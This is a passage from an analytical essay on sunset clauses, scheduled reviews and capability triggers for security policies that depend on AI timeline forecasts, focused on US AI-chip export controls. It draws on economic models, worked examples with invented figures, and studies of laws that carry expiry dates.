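# Sunset clauses, reviews and triggers for security policies that rest on AI forecasts

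## Policies that rest on AI forecasts, and the ways to revise them

A forecast-dependent policy is one whose justification rests on a prediction. US controls on the export of AI chips are the main example. Since October 2022, sellers have needed the US government's permission to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and much of the argument for that rule concerns what AI will be able to do in some future year. Governments rely on the same sort of prediction when they pay for chip factories, research and computing centers to win a race to very capable AI. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability is usually called a timeline.

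Forecasters disagree widely about AI timelines, so some of these policies rest on dates that will prove wrong. Legislators and agencies can prepare for that by writing an expiry date, a scheduled review or a moving limit into the policy. Readers can compare these devices by asking who must act, by when, on what evidence, and what the policy's default is, meaning what happens if nobody acts.

### How a chip export license works

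The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its main tool is the license requirement. The seller of a covered chip must apply to BIS before shipping, and BIS and other agencies then approve or refuse the application. Unlike a ban, a license requirement can allow sales to continue. Reuters's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* cites congressional data showing that the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

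Whether a sale needs a license depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. Until November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the requirement covered about 40 countries. It also applied worldwide to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China.

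Much depends on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies to an export license application. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to overcome a default refusal, while case-by-case review has no presumed answer. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from the first policy to the second. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year simply because firms are readier to apply when refusal is not the default. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that US customers will suffer no delay and that total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips.

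BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. So does a chip that performs 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, because doubling the speed by halving the precision leaves the score unchanged. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and move data to and from memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

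The November 2026 rule applies the same unit to whole data centers. It now requires a license for chips bound for any data center in the world that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, at 16,000 TPP each.

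The Entity List works differently because it names buyers. A company on the list needs a license even for goods that others can buy freely, and each entry has its own review policy. For SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, BIS presumes denial for everything under its jurisdiction, except for some items used on an older production line, which it reviews case by case, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The interagency committee that keeps the list adds a name by majority vote but removes or modifies one only by unanimous vote, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2024). This is a small, formal example of the ratchet effect, in which restrictions tend to be easier to add or tighten than to remove.

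### Why the case for controls leans on timelines

About three weeks before the first chip controls, President Biden's national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, set out their aim. The United States had until then followed a "sliding scale", which required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that approach was out of date and that, for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a ..."

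The change makes the policy harder to revise. Officials can check whether the United States has a two-generation lead, and they can raise the limit on exports as the best chips improve. But if the goal is as large a lead as possible, no measurement could show that the lead is large enough. Sullivan also gave no date by which the lead would produce benefits.

Arguments about AI timelines supply the date for a sunset or review. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, argues that the whole case for the controls depends on whether transformative AI is two or three years away or a decade or more. It cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has predicted "super powerful AI" by 2026 or 2027 and supports strong controls for that reason. It contrasts him with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who doubts that the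 controls can work over a longer period. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, describes and rejects a stronger version of the near-term argument, in which the first country to build artificial superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage over the rest. He puts this supposed advantage five to ten years away, so even the race argument has no single agreed timeline.

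Some official reasons for the controls depend much less on dates. In its November 2026 rule, BIS cites weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, all of which could worsen with gradual progress in AI. A failed timeline would therefore weaken the case for controls without necessarily ending it. It may also be hard to tell when the reasons no longer apply, because the government has never settled what the controls are meant to achieve. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists three possible goals: capping Chinese capability, slowing its growth, or shaping the conditions under which it develops. A reviewer would need different evidence to assess each goal.

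Public spending on race programs also depends on AI forecasts. Sullivan presented the controls and the CHIPS Act, which provides $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research, as parts of one strategy. A chip factory takes years to build, and its sponsors have to commit the money well before anyone can check the forecast timeline. If very capable AI arrives later than forecast, the factory can still be worthwhile as ordinary industrial policy, but spending that only a race could justify is harder to defend.

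### How a timeline forecast can fail

The near-term argument for controls depends on whether *A*, the year in which the AI that matters arrives, comes before *C*, the year in which China can make enough advanced chips for itself. Controls give an advantage only if it does, and the advantage lasts roughly *C* − *A* years. To use invented figures, if *C* is 2033, the advantage lasts about five years if *A* is 2028, but there is none if *A* is 2038.

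**If AI arrives later**, China reaches self-sufficiency first. By then, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, the controls will have cost US firms revenue and hastened China's technological independence. They may also have made a war over Taiwan more likely, because China would lose less if the island's chip production stopped. This would be a reason to loosen the controls or let them lapse.

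How much loosening would achieve depends on whether *C* responds to US policy. Triolo argues that restrictions sped up China's domestic industry. If so, an earlier relaxation might have slowed it. But Tang and Tran saw no sign that reopening H200 sales had altered China's drive to replace foreign chips, and they cite reports that Beijing made some imports conditional on purchases of domestic chips. They were writing only a month after the rule changed, which is early to judge an industrial strategy. If they are right, loosening would recover sales but would not delay China's shift to domestic chips.

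**If AI arrives sooner**, the gap between *A* and *C* widens and the controls are worth more, but only if they are already in force. A later refusal to export chips cannot recover those already in Chinese data centers. It can only limit further supply, and with it how widely Chinese firms can deploy the new systems. This implies tightening the controls early, before the evidence is complete.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, make the general argument that intervention can become less effective while officials wait for better information, much as border closures do little once a disease has spread. They also show how quickly events can prove that an expert underestimated AI progress. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's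 o3 model then solved over 25% of them, where earlier models had solved 2%.

Keeping a control too long is easier to repair than granting licenses in the expectation that AI will come late. Officials can still lift the control, though they will not recover the lost revenue, but they cannot get the chips back. This is a fair reason for supporters of controls to err on the strict side. The reason is weaker the more the controls themselves bring *C* forward, because that loss is also permanent.

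**AI arrives by a route the control does not cover.** A policy can fail this way even if the forecast date is right. Controls on shipments did not stop Chinese firms from renting the same chips in third countries, a gap that BIS moved to close only in November 2026. Limits aimed at training (building a model) did not suit a market in which inference (running finished models) came to need more of the computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek also released a competitive model, R1, that reportedly used far less computing power than US firms typically use.

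Tightening or loosening the same limit helps little in such cases. Officials have to measure something different, which encourages new kinds of evasion. Tang and Tran report a working group's estimate that if a cloud customer can split a sensitive job across ten clusters, regulators may need a threshold ten times lower to catch it. That would subject more lawful users to monitoring. The November 2026 rule partly addresses the problem by adding up computing power across linked data centers.

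### The devices for revision

A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. A review clause requires a body to reassess the policy by a set date, and the policy stays in force meanwhile. A capability trigger is a measured level of AI or chip performance that starts, changes or ends a policy. Under a rolling threshold, an agency recalculates a control limit on a set schedule, based on current technology. A waiver lets officials suspend a restriction without repealing it. A fixed minimum period, by contrast, bars officials from ending or loosening a policy before a set date, whatever they learn in the meantime.

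| Device | Who must act | By when | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Those who want the policy to continue | The expiry date | Usually open; whatever persuades the renewing body | The policy ends |
| Review clause | The body with the duty to review | The review date | Whatever the clause lists, if anything | The policy continues |
| Capability trigger | Whoever measures and certifies the level | When performance reaches the level | A stated test or specification | The trigger does not fire |
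| Rolling threshold | The agency that recalculates | Each scheduled update | Current chip performance or sales | The old limit stays and grows stricter relative to new chips |
| Waiver | The official who holds the power | Any time the law allows | The finding that the law requires | The restriction stays in force |
| Fixed minimum period | Nobody before it ends; then those who want change | The end of the period | None counts until then | The policy continues |

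Drafting details can reverse these defaults, because a sunset can apply to the relief from a restriction rather than to the restriction itself. In November 2025 BIS suspended a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) stayed the rule until November 9, 2026, and set no expiry date for the restriction, so under its terms the restriction would return without further action.

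Limits can also move on a fixed schedule or with the market. A January 2025 rule on chip foundries let certain chips avoid a presumption of control if they stayed under a transistor count, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives as 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. This limit rises without any further decision, but BIS fixed the steps in advance, so the schedule is itself a forecast of chip progress and can be wrong. A true rolling threshold would be reset at each update to reflect the chips then on sale. The January 2026 rule comes closer to this with its cap on shipments to China, which is a share of US shipments and so rises or falls with the US market. The same rule's TPP limit of 21,000 stays fixed until BIS issues another rule.

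Expiry dates, capability triggers and reviews each suit some forecast errors better than others. An expiry date helps when AI arrives later than forecast, because supporters must make the case for the policy again once the predicted year has passed. It helps little when AI arrives early, and it does harm if the policy lapses just as the forecast comes true. A capability trigger can respond to early arrival, as long as someone can measure the capability in time. Neither helps much when AI develops by an unexpected route, because the drafters chose the date or the test with the expected route in mind. A review can address this if the reviewer has the power to change what the policy covers.

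Existing AI rules are vaguest about what evidence should lead to their revision. Kolt and colleagues compared the provisions for change in four prominent frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and a US executive order that President Trump later revoked, and found that none specifies this. They do not think the omission is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. For chip controls, however, it allows opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Triolo takes the steady release of capable Chinese models as a sign that the controls have not worked, while a supporter can take the same releases as a reason to tighten them. A review clause does not settle this disagreement unless it specifies beforehand how to interpret such evidence.

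## What theory says about temporary policy and about persistence

An expiry date or a scheduled review is useful only if later evidence can improve a policy and someone acts on that evidence. Economists can value the chance to revise, and they have proposed several reasons why governments keep a policy after the case for it has weakened. A sunset clause counters some of these causes but does little about others. It also gives lobbyists a recurring date to work toward, and the target of a restriction learns how long it may have to hold out.

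### The value of being able to revise

The basic idea comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the choice between preserving land and developing it when the value of preservation is still unknown. Because development cannot be undone, preserving the land keeps the choice open. An ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out this advantage. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

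Economists call this advantage quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and the decision-maker can learn more while waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that for an all-or-nothing choice, quasi-option value is never larger than the value of the information in the decision as a whole. Some of his conclusions change when there are many levels to choose from, as when BIS sets a chip limit.

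Both exporting chips and restricting them can have irreversible results. Chips cannot be recalled once they have shipped, and lifting export controls would not undo any Chinese chip industry that the controls had helped to create. An official who counts quasi-option value for only one of these policies will overstate the case for it.

How the information arrives also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which the decision-maker learns the same amount whether or not development goes ahead. Much of the evidence about AI timelines is like this, because researchers will see how fast AI is improving with or without a chip control. But officials can learn how Chinese companies respond to a control only by imposing one.

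Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, considers policies that a government has to try before it can judge them. In his main example, an existing policy yields benefits of 50 per period. A new one costs 20 to introduce and has a one-in-five chance of yielding 120 per period. Otherwise it yields nothing, so its average yield is 24. At a discount rate of 10% per period, keeping the old policy forever is worth 500, while trying the new one first is worth about 586. Trying it is worth more because the government can return to the old policy after one bad period but can keep a successful policy indefinitely.

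This result depends on quick reversal. If the government needs four periods to find out that the new policy has failed, trying it is worth slightly less than 500. Listokin also gives an example in which the new policy is better on average but irreversible, and officials can learn its true value without adopting it. Adopting it at once is worth 700, and waiting one period is worth about 874. If officials could instead change either policy after four periods, adopting at once would be worth about 837 and waiting about 775.

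The legal form of a policy affects how experimental it should be. Listokin argues that legislatures find it hard to change statutes, while agencies can usually change their rules more easily. On that view, an uncertain chip limit is better tried as a BIS rule than written into a statute.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much revising a policy can be worth and how much of that value can be lost to inertia. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI timelines are short. A chip control gains 10 a year if timelines are short and loses 4 a year if they are long. The horizon is ten years, with no discounting. After year 3, officials receive a signal, positive for short timelines or negative for long ones, that is right 80% of the time.

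The control's expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 a year, so a permanent control is worth 16.

The chance of a negative signal is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56. After such a signal, the probability of short timelines falls from 40% to 0.08 ÷ 0.56, or about 14%, and the control loses an expected 2 a year. Dropping the control then avoids a loss of 14 over the remaining seven years. Being able to drop it therefore adds 0.56 × 14 = 7.84 to the control's value, which brings it to 23.8.

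If a negative signal instead leads to repeal only one time in five, it adds only a fifth of the 7.84. The control is then worth 17.6, so inertia removes most of the signal's value.

Now suppose that the control expires after year 3 unless legislators renew it. They never renew it after a negative signal, and they fail to renew it one time in five after a positive one. The remaining seven years after a positive signal contribute 19.04 to the control's expected value. Losing a fifth of that lowers the expected value with the sunset by 3.81, to 20.0.

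| Policy | Expected value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Permanent control | 16.0 |
| Control that a negative signal always ends | 23.8 |
| Control that a negative signal ends one time in five | 17.6 |
| Sunset that ends every control after a negative signal and one in five after a positive signal | 20.0 |
| No control until a positive signal arrives | 19.0 |

The sunset does better here than the rarely repealed control, but modest changes to the assumptions reverse this ranking. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

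| Assumption | Value in the example | The sunset is better than rare repeal if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of short timelines | 40% | Below 46% |
| Accuracy of the signal | 80% | Above 71% |
| Annual gain if timelines are short | 10 | Below 12.75 |
| Annual loss if timelines are long | 4 | Above 3.1 |
| Chance of repeal after a negative signal, without a sunset | 20% | Below 51% |
| Chance that a sunset ends the control after a positive signal | 20% | Below 33% |
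| Chance of renewal after a negative signal | 0% | Below 31% |

The forecast and the stakes matter as much as the legislature's habits. An official who puts the probability of short timelines at 50% should prefer the rarely repealed control. If the annual gain were above 24, even a negative signal would not justify repeal, because the expected gain from the remaining 14% chance of short timelines would exceed the expected loss. Two officials can therefore read the same signal correctly and still disagree about repeal. The example assumes values for the accuracy of signals and the frequency of renewals, and the real values are empirical questions.

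Each year that the signal is delayed reduces the value of acting on it by 1.12. A signal that arrives after year 3 adds 7.84, compared with only 2.24 after year 8.

The example also assumes that a control lost by mistake never returns. If legislators restored it after one year, the sunset would be worth 23.3, almost as much as perfect revision. But if buyers used that year to acquire all the chips they needed, restoring the control would achieve nothing and the value would fall back to 20.0.

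Waiting has quasi-option value if officials can never lift the control once they adopt it. Adopting it immediately is then worth 16, while waiting for the signal is worth 19.0. Waiting gives up 4.8 in the first three years but avoids an expected loss of 7.84 later, and that 7.84 is the quasi-option value. If officials can lift the control freely, they have no reason to wait, because adopting it now and revising later is worth 23.8.

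### Why policies outlast their reasons

Policies persist partly because repealing them requires more agreement than keeping them. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block the repeal of a new law on import duties, as Gersen recounts in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A sunset clause lets the president or a single house block renewal instead.

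Gersen explains the difference by separating the effort of enacting a law from the effort of maintaining it. Supporters of a permanent law need a lot of effort to pass it, but afterward they only have to block repeal, which is almost certainly easier than passing a new law. A temporary law takes less effort to pass and, if its term is short, less to defend, because opponents can wait for it to expire. To keep it beyond that date, its supporters have to pass it again. Gersen finds no general rule about which kind of law takes more effort in total.

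Economists have also shown how a policy can persist even when everyone behaves sensibly. The three models below rely on different mechanisms, so a sunset clause has a different effect in each.

**Voters do not know who will gain from repeal.** Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik developed this explanation in their 1991 article *Resistance to Reform*. Suppose a reform would give 51 of 100 voters 5 each and take 1 from each of the other 49, for a net gain of 206. If only 49 of the winners know who they are, the other 51 voters know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of them expects to lose 0.76 on average, so they vote no and the reform fails by 51 to 49, even though a majority would benefit.

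If the government imposed the reform anyway, the two hidden winners would discover their gains, and a majority would then want to keep a reform that the same electorate would have rejected in advance.

If the reform is to repeal a chip control, a sunset does not solve this problem. The 51 uncertain voters still expect to lose from ending the control, so they vote to renew it. They don't learn who gains unless the control stops for a while. A trial suspension would therefore help more than a renewal vote.

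*Policy Persistence*, a 1999 article by Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris, describes how a policy leads companies to make choices that pay off only while it lasts, which raises the amount they would spend to save it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a control costs the public 4 a year and legislators keep it if repeal would cost its beneficiaries more than that. At first, repeal would cost a company it protects only 2 a year, so legislators would repeal the control once its original purpose had gone. The company then builds a factory that is profitable only under the control. Repeal would now cost it 6 a year, so the control survives. The company's future income depends on the control, so it can oppose repeal without committing the sunk cost fallacy.

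Chip controls and race programs could create such interests. US data-center builders, for example, may plan around the priority the January 2026 rule gives their orders. In this model, a sunset helps only if companies believe, when they invest, that the policy will expire. If they expect renewal, they will adapt as they would to a permanent policy and lobby for renewal when the sunset date arrives.

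**Negotiators protect the default.** *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper, 2016) models two parties who bargain repeatedly as conditions change. Each agreement stays in force until they agree on something else, so each party has to consider how today's agreement will affect its position in later disputes.

Suppose a hawk and a dove must both approve any change to a control. This year the threat is low, and each would gain 1 from loosening the control. Next year there is a 50% chance of a moderate threat. In that case, the hawk would value the strict control at 3, but the dove would refuse to restore it. The hawk would lose an expected 1.5 next year if they loosened the control now, so it refuses, even though both agree the control is too strict today. The dove has a similar reason to refuse to tighten the control in a crisis, even when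 both want it tighter.

Dziuda and Loeper found that even parties with very similar preferences can behave as if they were far apart, and that very patient parties can reach complete gridlock. An automatic sunset helps because if every agreement expires and policy returns to the same fixed default, a concession today does not weaken anyone's position tomorrow. But every agreement needs a sunset for this to work. If legislators can replace an expiring law with a permanent one, the problem returns at the first renewal.

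These models assume that the parties can see how conditions have changed, but leaders may not want anyone to find out. In the model in *Learning Traps* (Sayed, 2025), citizens can remove a leader whose policy turns out badly, so a policy with informative results is risky for the leader. When people are fairly sure whether a policy works, leaders choose the most extreme version that will keep them in office. When people are unsure, and information would be most useful, leaders choose a compromise that reveals nothing about which policy is best. If officials behave this way, even a well-timed review may find little evidence to examine.

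### Whether emergencies produce a ratchet

The models describe inertia, which can preserve a loose policy as easily as a strict one. A ratchet effect is harder to establish because it would have to work in only one direction.

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known historical argument that crisis powers persist in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He studied the growth of the US government, especially through the two world wars and the Great Depression. In his account, the public demands action in a crisis and the government takes new powers. Officials often hide the cost by commanding resources, for example through conscription or price controls, instead of raising enough taxes to buy them. When the crisis ends, the government gives up some of its powers but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. New agencies and legal precedents remain, and people have become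 used to a more active government.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule rejected the general version of this argument in their 2003 article on civil liberties, *Accommodating Emergencies*. They argued that its supporters had not identified a mechanism that works in only one direction. If inertia protects emergency powers, it should also have protected the peacetime rules that those powers replaced. A ratchet would also imply that Americans lost more liberty with each successive war, and Posner and Vermeule pointed out that they did not. A measure may also outlast an emergency because it proved useful.

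Higgs and his critics were measuring different things, because a government can keep more economic power after a war while restoring free speech. Higgs's claim is also hard to test, because it compares the government after a crisis with the one that would have existed without the crisis. Government was already growing for other reasons, so its growth after a war does not by itself show that the war was the cause.

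Posner and Vermeule's objection to the idea of a universal ratchet is persuasive, but particular rules can still contain one. The voting rule for the Entity List, for example, favors restriction whether or not emergencies generally do.

Both sides of the dispute consider emergencies that end, after which people expect the government to give up its wartime powers. A policy that rests on a predicted AI breakthrough may never reach such a point. If the breakthrough does not arrive on time, forecasters can move the date and the policy's supporters can say that the danger is still ahead. An expiry date creates an occasion to question the policy, which events may never do.

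### The case against sunsets, and Gersen's answers

James Madison raised an early version of the lobbying objection in 1790, in reply to Thomas Jefferson's proposal that every law and constitution expire after 19 years. Madison argued that negotiation and lobbying around each expiry would bring instability and faction. Rebecca Kysar, a tax-law scholar, developed the objection in *The Sun Also Rises*, her 2006 article on expiring tax provisions. Interest groups have to lobby again at each renewal, and legislators can collect support from them each time. Legislators may therefore prefer to keep a provision temporary even when they are sure they will renew it.

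Gersen answers that a temporary law is worth less to an interest group than a permanent one, so the group should be willing to spend less on it, and several small campaigns need not cost more than one large one. He concedes that the lower cost of temporary laws may attract smaller groups that could not have afforded to lobby for a permanent one, which might increase the total waste. He calls his estimate highly speculative.

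Repeated lobbying can also discourage companies from misleading legislators. Companies often know more than legislators about a policy's effects, and they have reasons to hide what would hurt their case. If they must lobby again in three years, legislators can punish those that misled them. This would be useful for chip controls, where officials depend partly on the industry for information about sales and costs.

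Gersen's argument about price is a good reply to the complaint that sunsets increase spending on lobbying, but a weaker reply to the concern that lobbyists will decide which policies survive. His evidence on that second concern is mixed. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on employers, but it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire. In the worked example, a sunset loses its advantage over rare repeal if legislators renew more than 31% of controls after a negative signal, and organized beneficiaries could push renewals above that rate.

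Sunsets can also make a bad policy easier to pass. Gersen accepts that a temporary law is usually easier to enact and that legislators may examine it less carefully because they expect another chance to review it. The fair comparison may therefore be between a temporary control and no control.

Gersen's case for accepting these risks is strongest when a danger is new and poorly understood. People tend to overestimate a risk that has just become vivid, and legislators may be unable to resist demands for action. A temporary law lets them act without making a long commitment while public alarm is at its height. His main example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies that insure other insurers began to exclude terrorism, and Congress created a federal backstop for three years. By then, the private market had already begun to recover. Because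 the program was due to expire, Congress had to consider whether it was still needed.

Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument about the army. The US Constitution limits military appropriations to two years, and he wrote that this would force Congress to debate the need for an army and vote on it in public. Gersen notes that Hamilton's claim was plausible but not obviously correct, since renewal debates can be shallow.

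The other main objection is that the target of a dated restriction can wait it out. Suppose a restriction costs a foreign company 5 a year, and ending the conduct that provoked it would cost 20. If the restriction will last ten years, it costs 50 and the company should give in. If it expires in two years and has a 20% chance of renewal for the other eight, the expected cost is 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 18, and the company should wait. It should give in if the chance of renewal is above 25%. A government can therefore set an early expiry date without losing its leverage, as long as the target thinks renewal is likely enough.

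Gersen largely concedes that people who expect a law to lapse will put off costly changes. People who receive a temporary benefit will also rush to use it. Both reactions distort the evidence available at renewal. Legislators may end a burdensome law because it seemed to have little effect, or extend a tax break because it produced a burst of activity that would not have lasted.

He concludes that temporary laws work best when the important information comes from outside the policy, such as from scientific research. Evidence about AI timelines largely comes from outside, so it is a better basis for deciding whether to renew a chip control than how chip buyers behave while the control is temporary. For example, companies freed from restrictions by BIS's one-year suspension of its ownership rule have reason to buy early, so their purchases that year would be a poor guide to what they would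 buy under permanent relief.

A target can defeat a sanction meant to change its conduct by waiting for the sanction to expire. A chip control can still achieve part of its purpose while the target waits, because the target has fewer advanced chips during the years that matter. A credible expiry date might even weaken the incentive to build a domestic substitute. But Chinese companies would need to believe that the control will end, and a history of routine renewals would give them little reason to.

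## What studies of laws with expiry dates found

The worked example used assumed rates for how often legislators repeal a policy, renew it or let it lapse by mistake. Studies of real laws give some idea of these rates, but most count how many laws ended, and few examine whether the right ones did. The renewals of two US surveillance laws give more detail. These laws resemble chip controls more than most temporary laws do, because officials keep much of the evidence secret.

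### How often temporary laws end

In *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2018) found that most of the temporary laws he studied from Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had expired. This contradicts legislators' reputation for renewing such laws almost automatically. Temporary laws had also become more common, rising from 3.49% of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth, which ended in 2015.

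Some temporary laws deal with a single election or budget year and would lose their purpose anyway, so a high expiry rate does not prove that legislators examined the evidence and changed their minds. Bar-Siman-Tov found a wide gap between the Knesset's practice and the theory that temporary laws serve as experiments. In Shomrim's *The political turmoil*, he explains that Israeli governments sometimes use temporary laws to get past internal disagreements.

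US states have also put end dates on whole agencies. Colorado passed one of the first such laws in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982. Reviews of these agencies can be thorough. In Texas, according to the Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), an agency first evaluates itself, then the staff of a special commission study its performance, its costs and whether it is needed, and the commission holds public hearings.

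Richard Kearney, a scholar of public administration, reported in 1990 that twelve states had stopped their sunset reviews, for reasons that included the time and money involved, heavy lobbying and disappointment that few agencies had closed. Closures may be too narrow a measure of what reviews achieve, though. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes review as a bargaining tool, because a legislature that can let an agency expire has more influence over what the agency does.

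Jones and Quandt (2025) make the largest claims for state sunset laws in *An Iridescent Sunset*, which compares states from 1963 to 2022. For laws that put end dates on agencies, they compared each adopting state's output before and after adoption with output in states that had no such law at the time. They estimated that real output per person rose by about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years, with the gains tapering off after about five years. Their explanation is that the first reviews cleared a backlog of low-value agencies, and the remaining agencies then learned how to pass reviews.

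A rarer type of sunset applies to the regulations themselves. Under a law Tennessee adopted in 1991, a new rule expires within a year unless the legislature renews it. Jones and Quandt compared Tennessee with a weighted mix of other states and estimated a gain of about $3,000 per person. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, the results for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but statistically inconclusive. Idaho's reset of its rules, led by the executive branch, was too recent to judge.

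The 27% estimate is hard to believe. It implies about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade, which would more than double the usual rate. Most states also adopted their laws within six years of one another, which left few states for comparison during a period when an oil boom and a deep recession affected states very differently. Quandt acknowledges in his summary for the Archbridge Institute that the average effect becomes "meaningfully smaller" when he leaves out poorly matched states, and that some groups of states show negative effects.

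Both researchers work for organizations with an interest in the answer. Quandt is chief economist of the Cicero Institute, which promotes sunset reform in papers such as *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024). Jones works for Vulcan Technologies, which makes software for reviewing regulations. They have published their data and code, so other economists can check the result.

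An older review, *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005), was much less encouraging. It examined practice in nine countries and the EU for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and concluded that expiry dates and review clauses had done little to reduce the burden of regulation. An approaching expiry or review date mainly alerts a rule's defenders, who have expertise and a shared interest in keeping it, while officials who want fewer rules have no comparable allies.

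The reviewers' criteria also favored renewal. Most reviewers asked whether a rule served its goal, such as safety at work, and gave little weight to its costs. A review of chip controls would have the same bias if reviewers considered only whether the controls had slowed Chinese AI and ignored lost sales. But Wegrich and colleagues judged sunsets by whether they reduced regulatory burdens, so a careful review that rightly kept a rule would count as a failure.

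### Whether a sunset makes a law easier to pass

Gersen accepted that temporary laws are usually easier to enact. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel tested the idea in *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (2015), using a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). About 31% of the bills had a time limit, and 13% of those became law, compared with 5% of the others.

In their statistical model, the time limit explained only part of this gap. They estimated that a sunset raises a bill's chance of passing by about 60%, for example from 5% to 8%. Much of the remaining gap may come from the kinds of bills that carry time limits, such as regular spending bills that Congress is likely to pass in some form. The study covers a single Congress and does not show whether a sunset works by winning over opponents or in some other way.

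Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested directly whether sunset clauses change people's minds about a law. They recruited 1,639 US adults online in 2019 and gave each a description of one proposed health law. The laws were liberal (such as legal sites for supervised drug use), conservative (such as work requirements for Medicaid) or neutral. A third of the descriptions mentioned no sunset. In another third, the law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. In the rest, it would expire after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked.

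Neither kind of sunset raised support overall or among people who disagreed politically with the law they read. Within that group, liberals became more willing to support conservative laws, but conservatives did not become more willing to support liberal ones. Tying the expiry to evidence won no more support than setting a plain date.

The difference between liberals and conservatives is less certain than the overall result. Underhill and Ayres designed the sample to detect effects across all participants, and it included fewer conservatives (34%) than liberals (52%). They also ran many tests without correcting for false positives. Chip controls have supporters in both parties, so the neutral laws may be the best guide to them. Sunsets did not change support for those laws.

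The two studies can both be right, because members of Congress bargain over the text of a bill and survey participants had nothing to bargain for. A skeptical member can demand an expiry date in exchange for a vote. A sunset clause might therefore help a chip control pass Congress without increasing public support for it.

### Agencies that plan to revise their own rules

Regulators can commit themselves to revision without an expiry date. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed US environmental, health and safety programs for examples. They looked for agencies that had committed in advance to reconsider a policy and had made a systematic effort to produce new evidence for the review. They identified 32 programs with some plan of this kind but judged that only five had carried it out. The survey was a first search for cases,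 so the proportion is only a rough guide.

One of their main examples was the federal limit on fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. When the agency set a disputed standard for fine particles in 1997, the government also paid for a large research program on their health effects, so the next review had new studies to consider. But the agency has often missed its deadlines, and outside groups have had to sue to make it act.

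Most review clauses set a date for the review but don't require the research it needs. A clause that told BIS to reassess chip controls in three years would set only the date. To meet both conditions, it would also have to require someone to start collecting evidence soon after the control took effect, for example on smuggling or Chinese chip production.

### Surveillance powers with expiry dates

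Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2008 it added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), again with an expiry date. The reviews that followed varied a great deal in quality.

| Decision | Main evidence available | Result | What secrecy concealed |
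|---|---|---|---|
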